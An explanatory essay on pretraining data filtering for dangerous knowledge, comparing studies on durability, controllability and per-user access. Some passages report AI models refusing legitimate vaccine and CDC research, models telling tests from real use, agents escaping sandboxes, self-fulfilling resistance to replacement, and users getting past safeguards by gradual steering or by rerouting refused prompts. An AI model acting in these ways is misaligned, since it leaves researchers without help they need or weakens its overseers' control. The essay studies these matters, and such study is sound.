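Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents, of which 100 are on the subject. With a threshold of 0.9, a filter might remove 60 documents, including 54 of the 100. Its precision is 54 / 60, or 90%, but its recall is 54 / 100, or 54%, so the model can still learn from the other 46. With a threshold of 0.01, the filter might remove 500 documents, including 98 of the 100. Recall rises to 98%, but precision drops to 98 / 500, or about 20%. Only two documents on the subject get through, but the filter also removes 402 harmless ones.

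O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so it removed any document with more than about a 1% chance of being on the subject. This removed about 5% of the documents in the last stage of training, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

Their blocklist was even less selective. On a test set of labelled documents, it caught 982 of every 1,000 documents on the subject (98.2% recall), along with about 1,250 harmless ones (44.0% precision).

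Precision was probably much lower on the web, because over a third of the test documents were on the subject and the real share must be far smaller. If the real share were 1%, the blocklist's precision would be at most 12%, since it removed 8.4% of all documents. The main training set had about 410 million documents, so if 4.1 million were on the subject, even a recall of 98.2% would leave more than 70,000 of them in.

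A classifier that scores well on labelled examples can still be a poor filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they asked a model to write some. A large model with written instructions classified these best. But when the researchers used it as a second check on a smaller classifier, a model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. The smaller classifier worked better alone. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the invented documents.

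### What filtered models no longer know

Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate what a model knows. On the original WMDP-Bio questions, where random guessing scores 25%, O'Brien and colleagues scored 46% by always picking the longest answer. Three models that saw the answers but not the questions scored between 50% and 55%, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that all three got right. They also ran a version that never showed the model the four options together and instead checked which option it assigned the highest probability.

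| Training text | Questions with options shown | Questions with options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing, or barely better, when the answer options were hidden, but they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance when the options were shown. "Near chance" is therefore a fair description only of the results with the options hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests, in which case the remaining lead isn't knowledge of biology.

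Both filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On a broad set of exam questions that includes some biology, the blocklist alone lowered the score by 1.7 percentage points, and adding the classifier in the last stage reduced this loss to 0.1 points.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their filter reduced accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they measure it against chance:

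(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

They saw no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, code or prose, but the mathematics results were noisy. Their unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so the result gives little idea of how a filter would affect a model that knows the subject well.

Filtering seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for preventing habits such as abusiveness. Two other teams removed toxic or other harmful text from training data, and their models sometimes became easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the difference arises because precise technical knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no such knowledge to be abusive.

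### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise. If the aim is to remove medicine, a match report may mention a footballer's knee operation in one sentence, and deleting the report would also remove everything it says about football. Keeping the report leaves that sentence in the training data, and models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

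Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, too few to show much dangerous knowledge, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to preserve biology, the subject closest to it. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced those tokens. In the sentence "The striker missed the final after an arthroscopy", the filter would affect only the last word, and the model would still learn from the rest.

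The researchers compared filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens from the training data of models with 521 million weights. When token filtering and document filtering made the models equally worse at medicine, token filtering did less harm to their performance in biology.

They then expressed the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

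For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. An unfiltered model would need an hour of training to predict medical text as well as a model trained for 7,000 hours with token removal, and about 233 hours to match one trained for 7,000 hours with document filtering.

The figure of 7,000 is less reliable than it looks. The smallest model Rathi and Radford trained probably used about 1/900 as much computing as the largest, so the estimate seems to extend a trend line below their smallest model. Blanking out medical words also directly affects the loss on those words, and that loss may not reflect everything the model can do.

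Other tests support the same conclusion, though. The models with token filtering scored around chance on two medical exams but did not do noticeably worse on other subjects. When they answered common health questions in their own words, another model judged the answers about a quarter as coherent and relevant as the unfiltered model's and about a tenth as correct. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

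Both kinds of filter had more effect on larger models, because medical skill increases much more with size in unfiltered models than in filtered ones. Rathi and Radford also found that developers can make up for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold for removing text, provided they have enough computing power to train on what is left.

### What it costs to teach the subject back

Unlearning doesn't last long in an open-weight model. According to O'Brien and colleagues, further training consistently undoes it within a few hundred steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights.

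The researchers tested whether filtering lasts longer than post-training methods. They trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models improved on the WMDP-Bio questions but still scored well below the unfiltered model. A post-training method that scrambles how a model processes the dangerous subject had matched filtering at first, but it stopped working much sooner. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it, though the same training had no effect on the filtered models.

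Later work makes it hard to defend Casper's claim, in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement, that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" even after attempts to train it further.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from sentences. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers often release the models' weights, and some remove viral proteins from the training data to prevent misuse.

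The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. As in the language models, filtering had more effect at larger sizes. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered version improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered version at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. For other proteins, it improved 99% as much. Most of the lost performance was on one family of viruses, the one that the unfiltered models had learned best, and some other families showed almost no loss.

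Further training on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one specialised chip and cost 47 to 79 dollars. Smaller models cost less. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the data, but most of the relevant data is public. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so differences between neighbouring sizes could partly be luck.

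Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars. One of the paper's 10,000-step training runs took about ten hours on a single chip, which they price at 50 dollars. The models had not fully caught up by the end of that run, but O'Brien and colleagues, who trained them, say that continuing for a few thousand more steps would be cheap.

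Researchers still describe filtering as orders of magnitude more resistant than unlearning, but it can also be cheap to undo. If the 10,000 training steps needed to undo filtering cost 50 dollars, the 300 steps needed to undo unlearning cost 1.50 dollars. Filtering therefore raises the cost of recovery more than thirtyfold, but only to 50 dollars. Training one of these models from scratch took about 15,600 chip-hours, or roughly 62,000 dollars at the rate Maiwald and colleagues use.

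Getting the missing text may be the most expensive part of teaching a model a subject that was left out of its training. The WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues think that assembling a good collection of dangerous text might take tens of thousands of dollars and require hiring experts, though they don't know how good the collection would need to be. If they are right, filtering offers more protection when the missing knowledge is scattered or secret than when anyone can download it from a public database.

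### Working against the subject during training

O'Brien and colleagues removed real biology and also taught their models false biology, which they hoped would make recovery harder. They had a model rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the results into the training text. This slightly slowed further training, but it often improved the models' scores on the WMDP-Bio questions. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

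In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with a different addition to filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed tokens for one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They compared this method with document filtering, token filtering, and an unlearning method applied to an already filtered model.

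They then trained each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

| Method | 113 million weights | 521 million weights | 1,030 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 170,000 | 160,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 180,000 | 230,000 |
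| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 1,580,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the training needed by about 20 and slightly worsened performance in biology and other subjects. The advantage grew with the size of the model. But Glarou and Jaggi point out that 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's original training data. When they continued training past this point, the suppressed model ended up no worse at medical questions than the one with token filtering.

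These results make the large slowdown from token filtering less reassuring. Rathi and Radford's token filter was more than 200 times as effective as document filtering by their measure of learning, yet here token filtering only doubled the amount of retraining needed. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and filters, but it suggests that how little a model has learned is a poor guide to how quickly it can catch up.

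Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models also recovered after about 3,000 times fewer tokens than O'Brien and colleagues' models had withstood. Part of the difference probably comes from the tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which can improve just from picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues checked whether it could answer questions. Comparing claims about durability therefore requires checking what each study counts as recovery.

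### When someone supplies the missing text

Someone who has the missing text can get around a filter without retraining the model, by putting the text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with another model's help and gave their models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well. Filtering had removed facts about biology but not the ability to read a passage and use it.

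The post-training method that scrambles a model's processing stopped models from using dangerous information in a supplied passage, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. No combination they tried withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

In 2025 they didn't consider supplied text a serious weakness. They argued that if a search tool can find a dangerous document, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little.

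O'Brien changed his mind, writing in autumn 2026 that he was somewhat worried the paper had been too optimistic. He said that filtering does prevent a model from learning a subject, but that this isn't enough when anyone can download the weights. He thought his old argument had relied too much on the chatbots of the time. By 2026, AI agents were running experiments for him around the clock, and he found them a tremendous help even though he could already write code. An agent can find a document, work through it and apply it, which is much more than a search engine does.

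He still sees value in open-weight models, particularly for safety research, but he criticizes their developers for having barely begun to use the simplest protection and for neglecting research into stronger ones.

### Could a model work out what is missing?

Critics of filtering think that capable models could rebuild dangerous knowledge from related facts, as with acetone's boiling point. Someone could describe the effect they want without naming the forbidden subject, and the model could work out how to produce it from general science. People first discovered this knowledge without being able to look it up. Critics think a developer could stop a model from rediscovering it only by removing so much science or reasoning ability that the model would no longer be useful.

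Anthropic's experience partly supports this. In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse there, explained why the company decided not to rely on filtering training data to guard against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about weapons had relatively small effects. He thought going further would probably mean removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, and he expected AI agents that do their own research to make the problem worse. Anthropic instead relies on separate classifiers that check questions and answers. Wei gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the filters were or how much weapons knowledge remained in the models.

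O'Brien questioned how far this generalises. He asked, for example, whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related topics. His own team had replaced theirs with general biology documents, which he said prevented most of the damage to useful knowledge. The team's models kept their college-level biology knowledge, while their scores on the WMDP-Bio questions dropped close to chance.

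Experiments on model size also count against the objection so far. If larger models were better at filling gaps, filtering should affect them less. Rathi and Radford found that it affected them more, in language models of up to 1.8 billion weights, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same in protein models of up to 3 billion. Removing some families of viruses from the protein models' training data mostly affected predictions about those families, so the models had not learned much about them from the remaining data.

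Another result from the protein study favours the critics, because it shows that training on permitted data can restore some of the ability a filter removes. Maiwald and colleagues gave a filtered model extra training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. This closed 63% of the model's original gap with the unfiltered model in predictions for viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered one remained behind.

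None of these experiments settles how much a leading model could work out about a subject left out of its training. The largest model tested had 6.9 billion weights, and the tests mostly measured recall or prediction, without giving a model hours to reason through a problem from basic science.

Some knowledge should also be harder to infer than a boiling point. If an experiment's result follows no known pattern, a model can't deduce it and would have to find the result or repeat the experiment. Filtering is therefore likely to work better for arbitrary details than for general principles, but it offers little protection if the principles are enough to do harm.

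Another argument against filtering is that even a perfect filter would be unnecessary. A model with web search could still look up the missing subject, so the developer would have to train it not to or monitor what it does, and those protections would be enough without the filter. This is a reasonable case against filtering a model that stays on the developer's own computers. It fails for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off the monitoring and train away the refusals. If the model was filtered, that person would also have to look up the missing knowledge or train it back in.

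### What developers remove today

By August 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all said that they filter harmful text out of their pretraining data, according to statements cited by O'Brien and colleagues. None of the companies gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the results, so outsiders can't compare these filters with the ones in published experiments.

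Developers of biological models tend to be more specific. Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3-open removed a large set of viral proteins from its training data. But Scale AI, a company that supplies and evaluates training data, worked with Princeton and others and reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such models despite filtering, and that common techniques can recover it.

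The clearest recent example among large commercial models is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, announced it in autumn 2026 and planned to publish its weights by November 4. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in later training, but kept general programming. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot had found such material in the text for an intermediate stage of training and among the practice tasks.

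Moonshot tested K3.1 Pro on finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. Moonshot designed and ran the test itself, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the results.

Even if the figures are accurate, the effect is much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Hacking may be harder to separate from the knowledge the model is supposed to keep, since someone who can repair a flaw in a program already understands a good deal about how to exploit it. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. But K3.1 Pro still outperformed Moonshot's previous model on the test, so anyone who downloads the weights would have a more capable hacking tool.

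## Is a model that knows less easier to control?

In October 2026, the Labour MP Sarah Edwards questioned the UK AI Security Institute about how companies train AI models. According to a quotation posted online, she said she was not clear "why we need to train them on everything in the world". She suggested that if the public sector was going to use models for very specific tasks, narrower ones would be much easier to contain.

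Edwards sits on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which opened an inquiry into AI that month. The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, as a witness for the first session. A month later, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) said that the most capable AI differs from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes. Training a model on broad text helps developers sell it for all those purposes.

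Controllability is how reliably people can predict, direct, limit and correct what a model does. Suppose a council wants a model to read letters from tenants and pass each one to the right department. Its staff need to predict how the model will sort the letters, direct it with instructions, limit the damage if someone misuses it, and correct it when it makes mistakes. Narrower knowledge helps most with limiting misuse. It sometimes helps with the other three and sometimes makes them harder.

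### Predicting what a model will do

A narrow job is easier to test. If a model mishandles a fraction f of letters, the chance that a test on n randomly chosen letters reveals no mistakes is:

probability of seeing no mistakes = (1 − f)ⁿ

For a model that mishandles one letter in 10,000, this probability falls to 5% at about 30,000 letters. Staff who test that many without finding a mistake can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. To be as confident about each of 200 tasks, they would need 6 million tests. And nobody can list every kind of request that a general assistant will receive.

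This is an argument for narrow use, and the council can use a broadly trained model narrowly by giving it only letters. The model's other knowledge matters when something in a letter brings it out. For example, a tenant could hide instructions to the model in a letter, and a model with broad knowledge can respond to them in more ways. If the model lacks that knowledge, the tester has fewer behaviours to check.

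But gaps in knowledge make models unpredictable. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of their models' training data, then asked the models common health questions. The models often answered anyway. One answer called bone cysts "a type of bacteria" and then repeated "bacteria" over and over. Another was fluent but wrong, listing cancer and heart disease among the possible causes of dry lips. A developer who removes a subject still has to test how the model responds to questions about it.

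Tests are also unreliable if a model behaves differently outside them. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A model that had never read about AI evaluations might be worse at recognising one, but it could still recognise an artificial test from odd details, such as a company whose files contain only the problem under test.

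### Does a model have to know about harm to refuse it?

A model needs knowledge to follow instructions. If the council tells its model to mark letters that describe a danger to health as urgent, the model can't reliably mark one about a blocked boiler flue unless it has learned that a blocked flue can kill. Likewise, a model can't follow a rule against helping poisoners if it doesn't recognise a poison. On this view, a developer should teach a model about dangerous things and then teach it how to respond to them.

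Research on toxic text gives this view some support. Rathi and Radford cite two studies, by Longpre and colleagues (2023) and Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025). Removing toxic text from pretraining made models less toxic, but also worse at recognising toxicity and harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. The 2023 study used models far weaker than today's, but the 2025 study had similar results.

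Rathi and Radford tested whether removing medicine would cause the same problem. They took models with 1.8 billion weights that could already hold a conversation and trained them further to refuse common health questions in one sentence and answer general requests normally. They then gave the models new questions of both kinds and had another model identify the refusals. They repeated the training three times with different random settings.

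Replacing medical words with blank markers during pretraining worked best. A model trained this way refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but didn't refuse general requests notably more often. When the filter left the medical words readable, the model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Removing whole documents worked badly because the resulting model refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

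Only one of the two versions therefore supports the claim that token filtering makes refusal easier to teach. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that a model must learn a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the filtered model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It has rarely seen words like "arthroscopy", so it can learn to refuse questions that contain them. Toxicity is different because insults mostly use words that also appear in harmless sentences. "Pig" and "filthy", for example, are in plenty of children's books. A model trained on little abuse has learned the words but not how people combine them to hurt someone.

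A further experiment fits this explanation. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify a word's subject area from the numbers inside each model. In the larger filtered models, the classifiers could tell medical words from other words almost as well as in the unfiltered ones, but they struggled to tell neurology words from infectious disease words. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but would probably have trouble getting it to answer questions about migraine while refusing questions about viruses.

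The explanation might also account for the poor result from document filtering. Documents about other subjects still contain stray medical words, which could make it harder for a model to tell unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones, but this is a guess. The new questions in the refusal experiment came from the same collections as the training questions, so the results don't show how the models would handle someone trying to trick them. A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar might also refuse harmless questions about a new product or a rare hobby.

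### Adding context to unsafe text

A developer can also keep some unsafe material and change how the model meets it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined four steps:

- A classifier sorts web text into safe and unsafe.
- Software rewrites unsafe text as a safer narrative. For example, it might turn a post boasting about stealing from a shop into a story that includes what happened to the shopkeeper.
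- The researchers add artificial documents that show refusals of unsafe requests and explain the moral reasons for them.
- A special token marks unsafe text during pretraining, and the developer later uses it to steer the finished model away from writing such text.

The last step is like putting a site's name at the top of its pages. The label lets the model learn what unsafe text looks like while keeping that text separate from the rest.

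Together, the four steps reduced the success rate of attacks (attempts to get a harmful answer) on standard safety tests from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss of performance on general tasks. Because these figures measure the steps' combined effect, they are weak evidence for filtering on its own. Two of the steps give the model more information about harm, and a third labels unsafe text without removing it.

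This seems better than deletion for examples of abuse or cruelty. Almost everyone already knows how to be cruel, so deleting the examples wouldn't stop people from learning how. The model needs to recognise cruelty and respond well. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus are different, because the details themselves are dangerous and adding moral commentary wouldn't make them less useful to an attacker.

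### Limiting misuse

Limiting a model's knowledge helps most when someone is trying to misuse it. Refusals can fail, but a model can't recite a fact it never learned. Suppose 50 people seeking dangerous instructions get past a model's refusals. If an unfiltered model gives a usable answer half the time, 25 of them succeed. If filtering its training data cuts usable answers to one in 20, two or three do.

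This calculation assumes that people who get past the refusals are no better than anyone else at getting around the filter. But someone skilled enough to defeat the refusals may also know to paste the missing text into the prompt, where a filtered model can use it. If the model is open-weight, they can also cheaply train it on the missing subject. Filtering is therefore better at stopping casual misuse than determined attackers.

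Limiting what a model knows also does little about misuse that requires no specialised knowledge. Bengio and colleagues say the use of AI to write material for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented. A convincing scam letter requires the ability to write fluently and some idea of what worries people. The council's model needs both to answer tenants, so a developer can't remove them without making the model unfit for its job.

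The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Developers confine agents with sandboxes, passwords and monitoring software, and a model that has learned how to attack software is better equipped to get past all three.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, has suggested for this reason that limiting a model's knowledge of hacking would help people keep it under control. He expected this to be difficult to do without damaging ordinary programming skills, but thought it worth studying. Moonshot's modest results with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest he was right about the difficulty. Removing programming altogether might go further, but companies have little reason to do it because programming is one of the main things customers pay for.

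Some limits work regardless of what a model knows. If the council doesn't give its model a web browser or the ability to send emails, the model can't use them, however much it has read about hacking. Removing knowledge matters more when the job requires powerful tools.

### Correcting mistakes

If the council's model keeps sending complaints about damp to the parking department, staff have to change it and check that the change worked. This is easier with a model that does one job, because they can run the same test letters again. A change to a general model may affect tasks that nobody thought to recheck. A small model is also cheaper to retrain from scratch.

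A developer who filters out too much can easily correct the mistake by retraining the model, just as an attacker can retrain it to get around the filtering. If the council's model can't understand letters from tenants who need a stairlift or a wet room, the supplier can train it on suitable text or put a leaflet about disability aids in its context.

Removing too little data is harder to fix than removing too much, because the developer has to rely on unlearning or repeat the pretraining. This supports O'Brien and colleagues' choice of a strict threshold for biology, at least when the developer plans to publish the model's weights and won't be able to recall them.

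Correction also depends on someone noticing the mistake. A model that knows less about a subject may be worse at noticing its own errors in it, and the fluent answer about dry lips shows that such errors can look like correct answers. For the council, a model that asks a person to read any letter it can't place would be safer than one that always picks a department. But the supplier has to train the model to do this and test that it does, because leaving out knowledge doesn't produce that behaviour.

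### Should models read about misbehaving AI?

Some researchers ask whether developers should also filter out text about AI itself. Papers and forum posts describe how developers test, monitor and confine their models, and a model that has learned these methods could use that knowledge to evade its overseers. Unless developers filter them out, future models will also train on detailed accounts of what went wrong in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

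Stories about AI may also affect a model's behavior, because many of them show AI deceiving or attacking people, and post-training casts the model as an AI assistant. If someone tells the assistant that a newer model will replace it tomorrow, those stories may make it more likely to resist. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

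Researchers could test the idea by training otherwise identical models on different text. One might train on the usual stories about AI, another on none, and a third on extra stories in which AI behaves well. Researchers would have to replace any deleted text with something comparable, because otherwise a difference in behaviour might come from having less fiction or less computer science. They would also need to compare the models before and after post-training, because if post-training removed the differences, the stories would matter much less for the products people use.

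Rathi and Radford's explanation suggests that filtering would work better on the technical descriptions than on the stories. Descriptions of a particular monitoring method are like medical text, since they appear in relatively few documents and use unusual terms. Deceit and revenge are more like toxicity because they appear throughout human history and fiction. A model could therefore predict that a threatened character will lie without having read any stories about AI. By analogy with the studies of toxic text, a model trained without stories about deceptive AI might also be worse at recognising deception by another AI.

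Adding context to the stories therefore looks more promising than removing them. A developer could apply Maini and colleagues' approach by rewriting some of the stories, or by adding accounts of AI systems that accept correction. The existing experiments covered only abusive text and medicine, so their results are a reason to test the approach on these stories but don't show that it would work. Filtering out the technical descriptions would also make a model less useful to researchers trying to make AI safer.

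### Narrow models and restricted general ones

An organisation with one job to do can train a small model for it, fine-tune a general model, or put a general model inside software that allows only certain actions. A specific task therefore doesn't always call for a model with specific knowledge, though Edwards's question seems to assume that it does.

Rathi and Radford provide an example in which a small model did better. To build their filter, they needed software that could label individual words as medical or not. They scored candidates with F1, which combines precision and recall:

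F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ModernBERT-large, an existing general-purpose model with 395 million weights, scored 0.812 on web text. The researchers then trained two small models, one reading text forwards and the other backwards, and based the labels on both. The two models had 122 million weights in total and scored 0.880. Reading in both directions helps because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or computing, depending on the words before and after it.

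Narrow knowledge contributed little to this result. The small models had trained on educational web pages about many subjects, and when the researchers replaced half of that text with medical papers, the score hardly changed, at 0.877. Much of the labelling software's training data also came from large general models. The researchers found the example labels by using Claude to interpret patterns inside Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights. The purpose-built tool was cheap to run partly because someone had already paid to train general models.

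For harder tasks, the choice of text can matter more. In early experiments, Rathi and Radford found that models with 1.8 billion weights did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text, so they switched to a collection of educational pages. A small model can learn only a little about rare subjects from general text, so it benefits from training focused on them. This supports Edwards's suggestion when the subject is clear and plenty of text about it exists.

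A narrow job can still require broad knowledge. Tenants write about leaking roofs, but also about divorces, oxygen machines, religious holidays and dogs, and their messages include jokes and spelling mistakes. A model trained only on housing documents might not treat a power cut to a tenant's oxygen machine as an emergency. The council could add text about medical equipment, then family law, then other subjects, until the training data covered much of the web. Fine-tuning a general model on old letters avoids this, but leaves the model's other knowledge in place.

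Companies that sell AI for a single field often attribute its safety to its design. *Government needs vertical AI's rigor at a horizontal scale*, a FedScoop opinion piece by a former US federal worker, argues that products such as Harvey for legal work and Abridge for medical notes are reliable because they combine a model with fixed rules that produce consistent, checkable results. It does not compare their accuracy or cost with those of a general model, so it is more useful as an explanation of the approach than as evidence for it.

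Long tasks do give a reason to use checks, because small error rates compound. According to the article, some government processes involve 40 to 60 steps, each depending on the one before. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the whole process correctly only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it does so about 95% of the time. Fixed rules can catch errors such as a missing field or a wrong attachment before they affect later steps, whether the model is narrow or general.

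Government also has hundreds of functions, each with its own rules and data, and trying to cover them all tends to reduce depth and weaken safeguards, according to FedScoop's article. Computing might not be the main obstacle to building a separate model for each function. Training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models cost about 62,000 dollars, so 300 such models would cost about 19 million dollars, far less than a single leading model. But someone would have to collect the text for each model, then test and maintain the model. A government can instead rent a general model, whose developer spreads the cost of training over millions of customers.

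For the council's letters, the simplest protection is to restrict the model's output. If there are 12 departments, the software can accept only those 12 names from the model. At worst, a letter with hidden instructions then goes to the wrong department, even if the model knows a lot about nerve agents. The council loses that protection if it also asks the model to write replies, because a reply can contain anything the model knows.

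## Can one model know different things for different users?

A council can limit its model to 12 department names, but a company selling a general assistant must serve vaccine researchers, students and, occasionally, people who want to hurt someone. Many of their questions concern dual-use knowledge, which can be used for good or harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, says in The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* that the information used to make a biological weapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine.

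In spring 2026, a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship killed three people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ended its response on June 24, according to Reuters (2026). Digital Trends, citing a July investigation by the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with CDC researchers working with information about a pathogen during the outbreak. The Digital Trends article doesn't include what they asked or how much time they lost, so it is hard to judge how much the restrictions mattered.

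A vaccine researcher describes a similar experience in *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. After Lassa fever resurged in Nigeria, the federal government called on researchers to develop vaccines. When the researcher's lab tried to design one, an AI model's safeguards restricted the work.

After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in summer 2025, hundreds of users began asking about poisons and biological weapons, and experts reportedly judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in these exchanges. But according to Digital Trends, its executives were reluctant to make the models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers.

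### Four ways to treat users differently

| Approach | Cost | Who loses out | What stays in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models trained on different data | A full training run for each version | Users whose version lacks a subject they need | Whatever the filter missed or the model can infer |
| Refusals and classifiers on one model | Extra training, and software that checks each conversation | Anyone whose harmless question resembles a dangerous one | Everything |
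| Vetted access | Staff to review applicants, and paperwork for the applicants | Legitimate users who can't prove it or can't wait | Everything |
| Removable parts inside one model | About one training run, with more complicated engineering | Users without the part, even if their question is harmless | Everything, until the developer deletes the part |

Separate models divide knowledge between users most cleanly, but they cost the most. If one training run costs 200 million dollars, five versions cost a billion, and the developer has to keep all five running even if hardly anyone uses some of them.

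Companies already use a cheaper version of this approach by keeping an older model available. When a classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5.1, the system can pass it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user still gets an answer. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from a technology vendor, advises scientists to record which model answered each question, because a switch can make research harder to reproduce.

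### Checking each question

A model's refusals and the separate classifiers that check questions and answers both work one exchange at a time, so the same person can get an answer about a virus's symptoms but not about how to make it more infectious.

Because dangerous questions are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose users send a million biology questions, 100 of them from people planning harm. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 95 dangerous questions and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the questions it flags will come from people who planned no harm.

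When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it acknowledged that the model's safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an update that cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic expected the biggest improvement for everyday health and educational questions. The 85% figure measures how often the system switches models, not whether the classifier also became more likely to miss a dangerous question.

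Persistent users can get past these checks. Digital Trends reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco bypassed the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the restrictions.

A user refused by one company can also ask another. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes a request for help with a grant proposal to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and dangerous. Such research can contribute to vaccines, but someone could also misuse it. Anthropic blocked the request, then discovered that the researchers were using a third-party platform that automatically sent rejected prompts to a different AI model. The case also shows that the text gives a classifier little evidence of who is asking, because a sincere scientist and an impostor could submit the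 same proposal.

### Checking the person

Vetted access lets a company consider who is asking as well as what they ask. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic, argues in The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) that companies should restrict a wider range of biology to approved users. A company can be stricter with the public if it has another way to serve scientists, but a scientist who fails the vetting then loses access to more.

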